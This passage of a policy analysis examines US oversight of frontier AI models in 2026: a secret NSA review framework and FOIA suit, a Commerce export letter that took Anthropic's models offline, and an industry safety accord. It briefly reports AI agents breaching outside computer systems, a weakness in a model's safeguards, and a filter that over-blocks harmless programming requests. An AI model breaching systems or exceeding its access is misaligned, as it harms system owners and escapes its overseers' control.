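CAISI's page later included an assessment of a Chinese model, but it is unclear whether officials had exempted foreign models or relented. Either way, the White House probably broke no rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI had published by choice, so its superiors could easily overrule it.

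### A framework for invited companies

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that on 3 August an official confirmed the framework was final but gave no details. The next day, White House staff went through it with industry representatives. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies taking part in the process would learn the details.

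Sources briefed on the meetings told Axios, for *Inside Trump's AI framework*, that the government would keep models in high-security environments during the review, limit which employees could use them, and log who did. They said officials encouraged companies to submit nearly final models instead of early versions. These are sensible precautions, especially since the Congressional Research Service had warned that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

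The reported definition of a covered frontier model is harder to defend. The order bases the category on a threshold of hacking ability, but the framework reportedly requires a model to be closed (with unpublished weights), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose a national security risk. According to the sources, the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

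Excluding open models leaves out the cases in which a mistake is hardest to correct, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. The administration may have had good reasons. Reviewing models that people already have would achieve little, and American companies faced rapid advances by Chinese developers. Nvidia staff took part in the August meetings, and the company's chief executive, who promotes open models, had met Trump and the Commerce Secretary the week before. That doesn't prove that Nvidia influenced the definition. But officials settled a major policy question in a document that most legislators and developers could not read, which is close to what scholars of routine security work would expect.

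If officials read "state-of-the-art" literally, they could also exempt new models that are as capable as ones already covered. Suppose the best model in July solves 80 of 100 hacking tasks and counts as covered. If three rivals solve 95 by December, a new model that solves 80 is no longer state of the art and may escape review, though it is as useful to a criminal as the July model was. An absolute threshold, which the order seems to call for, would avoid this problem but cover more models every year.

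Axios also reported that various officials, rather than a single office, would take part in the review. That would make the NSA director's responsibility under the order less clear.

### Thirty records and sixty pages

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes the concentration of power in the presidency, filed a FOIA request on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that officials were choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without legislation or outside oversight. The group accepts that frontier models need rigorous testing. In the lawsuit, the group calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The defendants are two White House offices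 and the Commerce and Treasury departments, but not the NSA.

*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government soon handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little. In mid-September the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, documents naming the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, apparently the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order created. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with the group that month.

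The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, sent the refusal in a letter dated 30 October. It included a *Vaughn* index, a list that agencies use in FOIA lawsuits to describe each record they withhold and the exemption they claim. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, gives the details.

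| Withheld record | Length | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 pages | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could use a model early | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. Exemption 3 protects records that another statute keeps secret, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president.

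The first message about trusted partners in the index is dated 25 June, about five weeks before the framework and a day before OpenAI confirmed its restricted release. The index doesn't name the model, so the message may be unrelated to that release. Either way, officials were already clearing organizations for early access before they had finished the framework meant to govern it.

The government said it withheld the partners' names because they came from confidential customer lists. This suggests that a developer's existing customers had the best chance of early access. The June order mentioned rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might receive covered models, but the smallest of them may not be on any AI company's customer list. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that a say over trusted partners would let officials pick winners and losers, and outsiders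 can't check whether officials have done so while the names are secret.

The only record the government identified on legal authority was the draft order, written three days after the cancelled ceremony. The description of that draft mentions a discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Apparently these offices had no final document explaining why the scheme was lawful, or none that they thought the request covered. They also listed no terms for GOLD EAGLE.

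### Was the framework classified?

Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information. The June order classifies the benchmark but does not call the framework classified. Axios likewise reported in August that the benchmark was classified, and that the White House had no duty to release the framework and had decided to keep it private. Before the October letter, officials don't seem to have said publicly whether the framework was classified. In that letter, they warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

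This raises questions for a court. If the framework was already classified when White House staff went over it with company representatives in August, everyone who saw the classified parts should have had a security clearance. The government also claims Exemption 1 for emails to AI companies, although officials are not allowed to send classified information by ordinary email. There are innocent explanations. The staff may have given companies an unclassified account, the emails may have gone through a secure system, or the full list of partners may be more sensitive than any single message.

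Exemption 5 fits the framework even less well. Courts generally let agencies protect the drafts and advice that precede a decision, but not the final policies they apply, which lawyers call "working law". The framework is dated the day before the order's deadline, and an official called it final. The government could reply that a document created for the president is different, and it could also invoke other exemptions. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims by early November.

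Hickok predicted in June that FOIA requests would not work, and so far she has been mostly right. But the suit forced officials to count the records, date them and give their reasons for secrecy in writing, none of which they had done voluntarily.

### The case for the arrangement

Keeping the benchmark itself secret is easy to defend. A published set of hacking tasks would help attackers, as even Hickok grants, and developers could train their models on it.

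The NSA is also a reasonable choice for the technical work. It specializes in breaking into and defending computer systems, while CAISI is small, and Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI could keep up with the releases. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) defends the order by saying that an "early look" will make the government more aware of security risks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* goes further and argues that a government benchmark able to detect dangerous models would be a stronger basis for review than President Biden's 2023 order. This is plausible if the benchmark works, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

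Officials also needed to act quickly. During the summer of 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, breached outside computer systems in several incidents. Anthropic had disclosed the fourth by 10 September, according to CBS News. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said that the issues had gone from theoretical to urgent within weeks. Officials could not have spent two years on a rulemaking in those circumstances. But Arnold also concluded that voluntary reports from AI companies had proved insufficient, which is a problem for a scheme that relies on companies to volunteer.

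Frazier and Rozenshtein defended even the 90-day draft. Without a settled process, they argued, the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. They also expected a government without a plan to overreact after the first serious attack. The events of June partly support them, since the interventions against Anthropic and OpenAI came before the framework was finished. However, their argument depends on companies and the public knowing the process. A secret framework may give stable rules to the companies taking part, but it is of little use to other companies or the public.

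None of these arguments justifies keeping the whole framework secret. Attackers would gain little from learning how long a review may take, whether open models are exempt or how a developer can contest a designation. The NSA could publish a summary of the rules and keep the test tasks secret, much as BIS proposed in 2024. If the arrangements for storing models are sensitive, officials could black out those lines in the seven-page document, although they maintain in their letter that no part can reasonably be separated and released.

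Koopman, who objected that a company can't refuse the designation, and his colleague Chilson worry about government holding back American AI, while Hickok worries about what it hides from the public. Their remedies would differ, but all three have reason to want the threshold and the framework published.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of it. It would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out.

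The SI Force, a temporary task force, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers. The study covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control and accountability of models.

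On 3 December the force met the six companies that had signed an accord with the White House in September: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, whose leaders had been on the guest list for the May ceremony, was not among them. The accord contained four commitments but no dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies now agreed to each form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by the same day.

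The White House said the controls are meant to keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. This aim is a fairly direct response to the summer's incidents.

The deadline for hiring auditors has no legal force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The dates rest only on the companies' agreement and whatever consequences they fear if they break it.

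Still, these commitments are more open than the August framework. The White House published them on social media the same day, so in January anyone can ask Meta whether it has hired an auditor. The hiring date matters less than what the auditor may examine and whether the public will see the findings. A company that selects and pays its own auditor can get useful criticism, but it can also choose a lenient auditor.

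The accord does not appear to have replaced the framework. In its account of the December statement, Reuters doesn't mention the June order or report that any part of it was revoked. Officials were still clearing trusted partners in mid-September, and Conner was treating the framework as a working system in October. He could not tell, however, which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The two schemes probably operate side by side, one for tests before release and the other for safety controls inside companies.

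Civilian testing has meanwhile moved closer to the White House. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, staff at the centre formerly called CAISI were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

### The five tests and the theory's predictions

The framework does reasonably well on legal authority only if it is voluntary in practice, which OpenAI's experience in June makes doubtful. It does badly on published reasons. The order's general aim is to protect the country from AI-enabled hacking, but officials have not publicly explained the threshold, the exemption for open models or any designation.

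Selected companies could object beforehand, and the drop from 90 days to 30 suggests that their objections had an effect. Hospitals, researchers and smaller developers had no similar chance. FOIA lets a judge read the withheld pages in private, but only to decide whether the public may see them, not whether the threshold is sound.

Reversing a decision depends almost entirely on the executive branch. The president can revoke the order, and the NSA director can presumably change a designation. A developer can decline to take part but has no obvious way to get a designation overturned in court. Critics who think the threshold is too high, and that the NSA is letting dangerous models through, have nothing to challenge because the public doesn't learn which models passed.

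The prediction that companies would learn of decisions before legislators and the public has the best support. Industry staff went through the framework in August, and three months later the government was still refusing to give a plaintiff any of it. But the prediction is too broad, because companies outside the August meetings knew no more than newspapers had reported. The scheme therefore informs some companies before others, as well as before the public.

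The record also fits the prediction that pressure to loosen a control will come from companies or from within the executive. Sacks and the industry stopped the first draft, and no court or committee helped shorten the review. Six months is too short a time to judge whether the controls will outlast the concern that produced them.

Legislators have been more attentive than the theory predicts. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI's reports had stopped, a question about a routine practice rather than a declared emergency. There is little sign that their questions changed anything. CAISI's earlier publications helped members notice that reports were missing, whereas a classified benchmark has never had a public version whose absence they could notice.

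The contrast between security and civilian agencies is less clear than critics of the NSA suggest. The NSA's threshold is more secret than the one BIS proposed in 2024, but the White House, not the NSA, withheld the framework, and the administration also told CAISI, a civilian testing centre, to stop publishing. Both decisions are consistent with the presidency wanting secrecy and using whichever agency was convenient. If that is correct, giving the NSA's job to a civilian agency would not by itself make the results public, because an agency with no legal duty to publish can be given the same instruction.

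## What happened when the Commerce Department restricted an AI model by private letter?

In June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the civilian Commerce Department, forced an AI model off the market. It used an is-informed letter, a private letter telling one company that it now needs an export licence for a stated item or transaction. The NSA-centred framework, by contrast, is formally voluntary.

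BIS sends these letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters are not published, usually concern particular customers, and often come before a wider public restriction. The June 2026 letter was much broader, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

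### Eighteen days

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, which passed many questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to invited organizations, for use in defending computer systems. Government staff had tested Fable 5 before its release. A person close to the company said the staff had also approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

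At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, after Amazon researchers had reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

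In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

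In the first days after the letter, the company's technical staff met officials almost daily, and negotiations continued for more than two weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June. Lutnick then eased the restriction in two steps.

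| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign national | Licence needed for any foreign national |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed organizations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff | No change |
| 30 June | Licence requirement withdrawn | Licence requirement withdrawn |

The second letter had an attached list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The controls ended on 30 June, 18 days after they began, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day.

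Lutnick attached conditions. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented the customer in the lawsuit, he wrote in the last letter that Anthropic had committed to find and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane objects that he set no criteria for reinstating it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

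In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, and provide computing power for government research. Some of this continued nearly two years of joint testing, so it wasn't all a concession. Anthropic also trained a new filter against the reported weakness. The filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the product changed slightly for users who had no part in the negotiations.

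Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence after 30 June, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have the model. Officials therefore kept some influence over who could use it after giving up formal control.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two powers. Under 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Under 15 C.F.R. 744.22, part of the export regulations, BIS can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

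Neither power is a good fit for the letter. A rule about military intelligence in a handful of countries is an odd basis for stopping civilians elsewhere, such as a nurse in Canada, from using a chatbot. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual grounds for concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they read the 2018 act as requiring before officials identify an emerging technology for control.

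More fundamentally, Anthropic may not have exported anything. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on a server. The regulations do cover some transfers inside the United States, called deemed exports. If an American engineer gives a foreign colleague controlled source code, the law can treat this as an export to the colleague's home country. But in that case, the colleague receives the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user never receives the weights, source code or design, so Anthropic has not "released" any of them.

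BIS's earlier positions support this. In a 2016 rule, it said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power. This is weaker evidence, because legislators sometimes propose bills to confirm a power an agency already has.

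The government's best answer is that a rule protects very little if it covers a model's weights but not the service. A foreign intelligence service has little need to steal the weights if it can ask the model to find security flaws. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the most strategically important risks come from using advanced AI rather than possessing it. Remote access can also give away some of the technology through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this.

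The distillation argument would probably fail, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers probably aren't a controlled release just because someone could use them to distill the model.

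The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. Answers do reach the user, but Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

The government could also argue that it had to act quickly. By its own account, Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and each day of public notice would have given attackers another day to exploit any serious flaw. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

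The strength of the urgency argument for the letter depends on how dangerous the weakness was. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. If so, Chinese intelligence officers could have obtained what Amazon found without using Fable 5. But Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and its comparison covered only the reported results. Officials could reasonably have feared that the same weakness would expose more of the model's abilities.

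On the whole, the government's argument is more convincing as a reason for Congress to pass a new law than as a reading of the existing one. BIS also had a more open option under existing rules. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS had identified the technical features that concerned it, it could publish a control in a holding category the regulations keep for such items. Every developer would then know roughly where the threshold was.

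### A lawsuit without a ruling

The customer that sued, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada, whom the letter covered. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The company asked a federal court in Washington to annul the directive and said it would seek a preliminary order to suspend it in the meantime.

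Export controls are exempt from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so Legion couldn't rely on the usual claim that officials had acted arbitrarily. It argued instead that the government had exceeded its statutory powers, including those in the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore never decided whether remote access to a model is an export, and BIS can still claim in future letters that it is.

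This could easily happen again. Legion sued 11 days after the letter, which is quick for a small company, and the controls ended a week later. American courts sometimes hear a dispute after the harm has ended if the harm is likely to recur, but they need a plaintiff willing to keep paying lawyers. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, did not join the case. It was negotiating with the department and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that open conflict with the administration could have endangered the sale.

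### Was Anthropic a target?

Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Some observers suspected that the Commerce letter targeted Anthropic for the same reason.

The treatment of Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, is some evidence against this. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI announced a restricted release of GPT-5.6, as the government had requested. It had shown officials the model's capabilities and given them the names of its first partners. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that the administration had approved those partners. Mythos 5 was likewise due to return only to organizations that officials had cleared.

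The methods were still very different, since OpenAI received a request and Anthropic a legal order with criminal penalties. One explanation is that Anthropic had already turned down a request. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted calls to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If the letter was a response to that refusal, the motive would be less troubling than revenge for the Pentagon dispute, but it would still raise doubts about how voluntary such requests are. The suspicion of revenge is hard to confirm or rule out because the department applied no published standard. If it had announced beforehand what kind of weakness would lead to a restriction, anyone could have checked both companies' models against that standard.

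### The July hearing

In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The hearing was about the budget, but members asked him about the Anthropic letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler told them there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one. When a company applies for an export licence, officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. BIS doesn't need their formal agreement to send an is-informed letter, so it can impose a licence requirement with fewer internal checks than it needs to decide on an application.

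Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House before the department sent the letter. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation itself, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing unit.

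That answer seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But this is the company's summary of their opinion. The researchers may have tested the old safeguards only after the letter, or thought them strong but not strong enough for this model. A published assessment would probably have made this clear.

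Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the president's June order. Critics had already made this connection, arguing that the possibility of export controls made the voluntary framework voluntary in name only.

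Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules that apply to everyone. Republicans had complaints too, though not simply the same criticism. Keith Self of Texas asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Bill Huizenga of Michigan asked why BIS had not acted on an October 2025 letter from four committee chairmen that identified high-risk sectors, such as subsea cables.

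The hearing seems to have changed very little. It established that the letter had skipped interagency review, and it produced Kessler's remark about tools, which will both be useful to future plaintiffs and legislators. But members did not obtain the risk assessment or any criteria for the next restriction, and the framework that officials finished in August was secret. The department also doesn't appear to have publicly answered the twelve questions in the June letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published, although that letter offered a classified meeting if necessary.

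BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, and Congress could have made some of that money conditional on published criteria for restricting models. The Foreign Affairs Committee can't do this alone, because other committees control spending.

### A civilian department with a security power

The restrictions didn't require an intelligence agency's involvement. In 2024, BIS published a proposed threshold for AI reporting and asked for objections. In 2026, the same civilian bureau restricted two models without publishing a threshold or warning their users, because it had chosen a power that required neither. The NSA director can designate a model in secret, but the designation alone doesn't take the model away from anyone. Reformers who want a civilian body in charge of AI risk will therefore also have to limit the powers it can use. Involving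 a security agency can sometimes add a check, since interagency review would have given the Defense Department a chance to question the letter.

On legal authority, the letter has one advantage over the NSA's framework, because Lutnick named specific provisions that lawyers could examine once Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. Most of the lawyers who wrote about it doubted that those provisions covered the restriction, and no court has settled the question.

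The letter falls short on accountability because the Commerce Department did not publish its reasons. The public learned about the order from Anthropic and about its legal basis from a leak. Anthropic could hardly have hidden the disappearance of a product with so many users, but a company that received a similar letter about an unreleased model might not disclose it.

Customers had no chance to object beforehand, and Anthropic had very little, even if the reported request to withdraw Fable 5 gave it some warning. Anthropic was the company most affected, yet it got its first written notice when the order took effect. This counts against the prediction that affected companies will learn of decisions early enough to influence them. Amazon, whose researchers reported the weakness, may have had the most influence beforehand of any business.

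Independent access to the evidence was also poor, because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order. The Next Web reports that Britain's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when the order cut off its access. The department thus shut out, presumably by accident, one of the few outside bodies that could check its claims.

Lutnick reversed his own order after private talks, probably faster than a court would have, but on terms that let him reimpose it. Judges considered the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic because the company sued. In August a federal judge ruled that the Defense Department had acted illegally, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. In a separate case, a divided appeals court sided with the Pentagon, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports, and Anthropic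 has asked that court to reconsider. No judge heard and ruled on arguments for the people who lost access to Fable 5.

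## Can the existing overseers of US intelligence agencies judge decisions about AI risk?

The House foreign affairs committee questioned the head of BIS in July 2026 but did not obtain the risk assessment behind the Anthropic letter. Americans mainly rely on more specialised bodies to oversee the government's secret work, and these are allowed to see classified material. Congress set up several of them after investigations in the mid-1970s exposed illegal spying on Americans, and added a civil liberties board after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress designed none of these bodies to judge whether a company's AI model is too dangerous to release.

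| Overseer | What it may see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence committees | Classified information on intelligence activities | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, draft laws, authorise budgets |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most federal records, with weaker rights over intelligence | Audit programmes and report to Congress |
| Inspectors general | The records of their own department or agency, with some security exceptions | Investigate, subpoena documents, recommend changes |
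| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified records on counterterrorism | Review programmes, advise, report |
| Federal courts | Evidence relevant to a case before them | Annul a decision or order disclosure |

Only the courts can overturn a decision directly. Congress has to pass a new law to overturn one, and the president may veto it.

### Committees and auditors

The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed a year later. The National Security Act requires the president to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. That requirement clearly covers the NSA's spying. A decision about a company's AI model is less clearly an intelligence activity, because the NSA also has a cybersecurity mission, which other committees help to oversee. Executive Order 14409 doesn't require the NSA director to report designations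 to anyone in Congress.

The committees can still ask questions, and the Senate has a say over who becomes NSA director. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2026) records a public session on 29 January with Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, the nominee for the post. Trump signed the order four months later, so the senators could not have asked Rudd at the hearing how he would apply it.

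In July the same committee voted 9 to 8, along party lines, to back Jay Clayton's nomination as director of national intelligence, according to The Record's *DNI nominee Clayton wins Senate panel's approval* (2026). Trump later put Clayton in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. A committee this evenly split is unlikely to issue a subpoena that the president's party opposes, though one vote on a nominee is weak evidence of how senators would handle a secret threshold.

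GAO, which ruled against the Commerce Department over the AI Diffusion Rule, is better protected from the president. It belongs to Congress, and its head serves a single 15-year term that the president can't cut short. Its auditors, some of whom are scientists and engineers, routinely check whether a programme works as well as whether it is legal. On paper, GAO is therefore the best equipped of the five to examine a test of AI models.

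GAO's weakness is its limited access to intelligence agencies. It can sue most agencies for records, but not for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The Justice Department has argued since 1988 that GAO may not review intelligence activities at all, because Congress gave that job to the intelligence committees. A 2010 law required the Director of National Intelligence to write rules on GAO's access, and the resulting directive encourages agencies to cooperate but leaves them a good deal of discretion. GAO could therefore audit CAISI or BIS far more easily than the NSA.

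### Inspectors general since January 2025

An inspector general works inside a department but reports to Congress as well as to the department's head. The NSA and the Commerce, Defense and Treasury departments each have one. An inspector could read the NSA's test records and find out, for example, whether the testers followed their own procedures or gave one developer extra time. But the defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain sensitive matters, though he must explain why to Congress. Inspectors can also recommend changing a decision but can't change it themselves.

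On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found the dismissals unlawful but refused to reinstate them, because the president could give Congress notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

Some oversight offices have since gained new leaders. *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a group of confirmations that August, several of them to agencies that the administration had downsized or otherwise weakened. An inspector who takes over such an office may still do good work. But anyone thinking of investigating one of the president's priorities now knows how quickly the president can fire them, and outsiders can't tell how many investigations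 inspectors decide not to open.

### A counterterrorism board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has some of the powers needed to review secret AI decisions, but its remit is narrow. Its members may read classified files, and it publishes reports that the public can follow. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes the Board's task as analysing and reporting on the government's actions against terrorism. The Board checks whether officials balance those actions against privacy and civil liberties.

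A test of how well AI models can hack probably falls outside that remit, because it mostly concerns threats from criminals and foreign spies. The Board has read its powers cautiously before. Its 2014 report on Section 702, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, concentrated on terrorism because of the Board's mandate and left out the programme's use in cybersecurity. *In Advance of USA Freedom and CISA Fights* (2014), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, describes this omission as troubling.

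The Board would have a better claim to review CAISI's tests for biological and chemical weapons if officials justified them as protection against terrorists. Even then, it would mainly ask about privacy and liberty. It could take up Hickok's question of what it means for privacy when the government gets early access to systems trained on huge quantities of data about ordinary citizens. Whether a model should wait 30 days for release falls outside those concerns.

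The Board's remit matters less at the moment because the Board has too few members to act as a board. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, but Trump removed its three Democrats in January 2025, which left one Republican, Beth Williams. Travis LeBlanc, one of the three removed, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the Board cannot conduct board-level business without a quorum.

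The Board's staff can still publish reports. In April 2026 they issued one that largely praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might miss threats by searching too rarely for Americans' information, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Critics at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and elsewhere objected that the Board lacked the independence and the multiple members that Congress had designed it to have. A spokesperson answered that the full Board had adopted rules for such staff reports in October 2024. Those rules cover the procedure, but they don't address the critics' objection that no other member remained who could disagree.

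LeBlanc and another dismissed member, the computer scientist Edward Felten, sued to get their seats back. Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favour in May 2025 (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025), but the D.C. Circuit suspended his order on 1 July (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The court then put the case on hold to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (case history by Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025).

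The Supreme Court issued that decision on 29 June 2026, holding by six votes to three that Congress may not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the reasoning covers agencies with executive power, such as those that write binding rules or bring cases against private parties. The Board only investigates and advises, so its former members can argue that the ruling doesn't apply to them. But the Board's statute doesn't expressly protect its members from dismissal, which makes their case harder.

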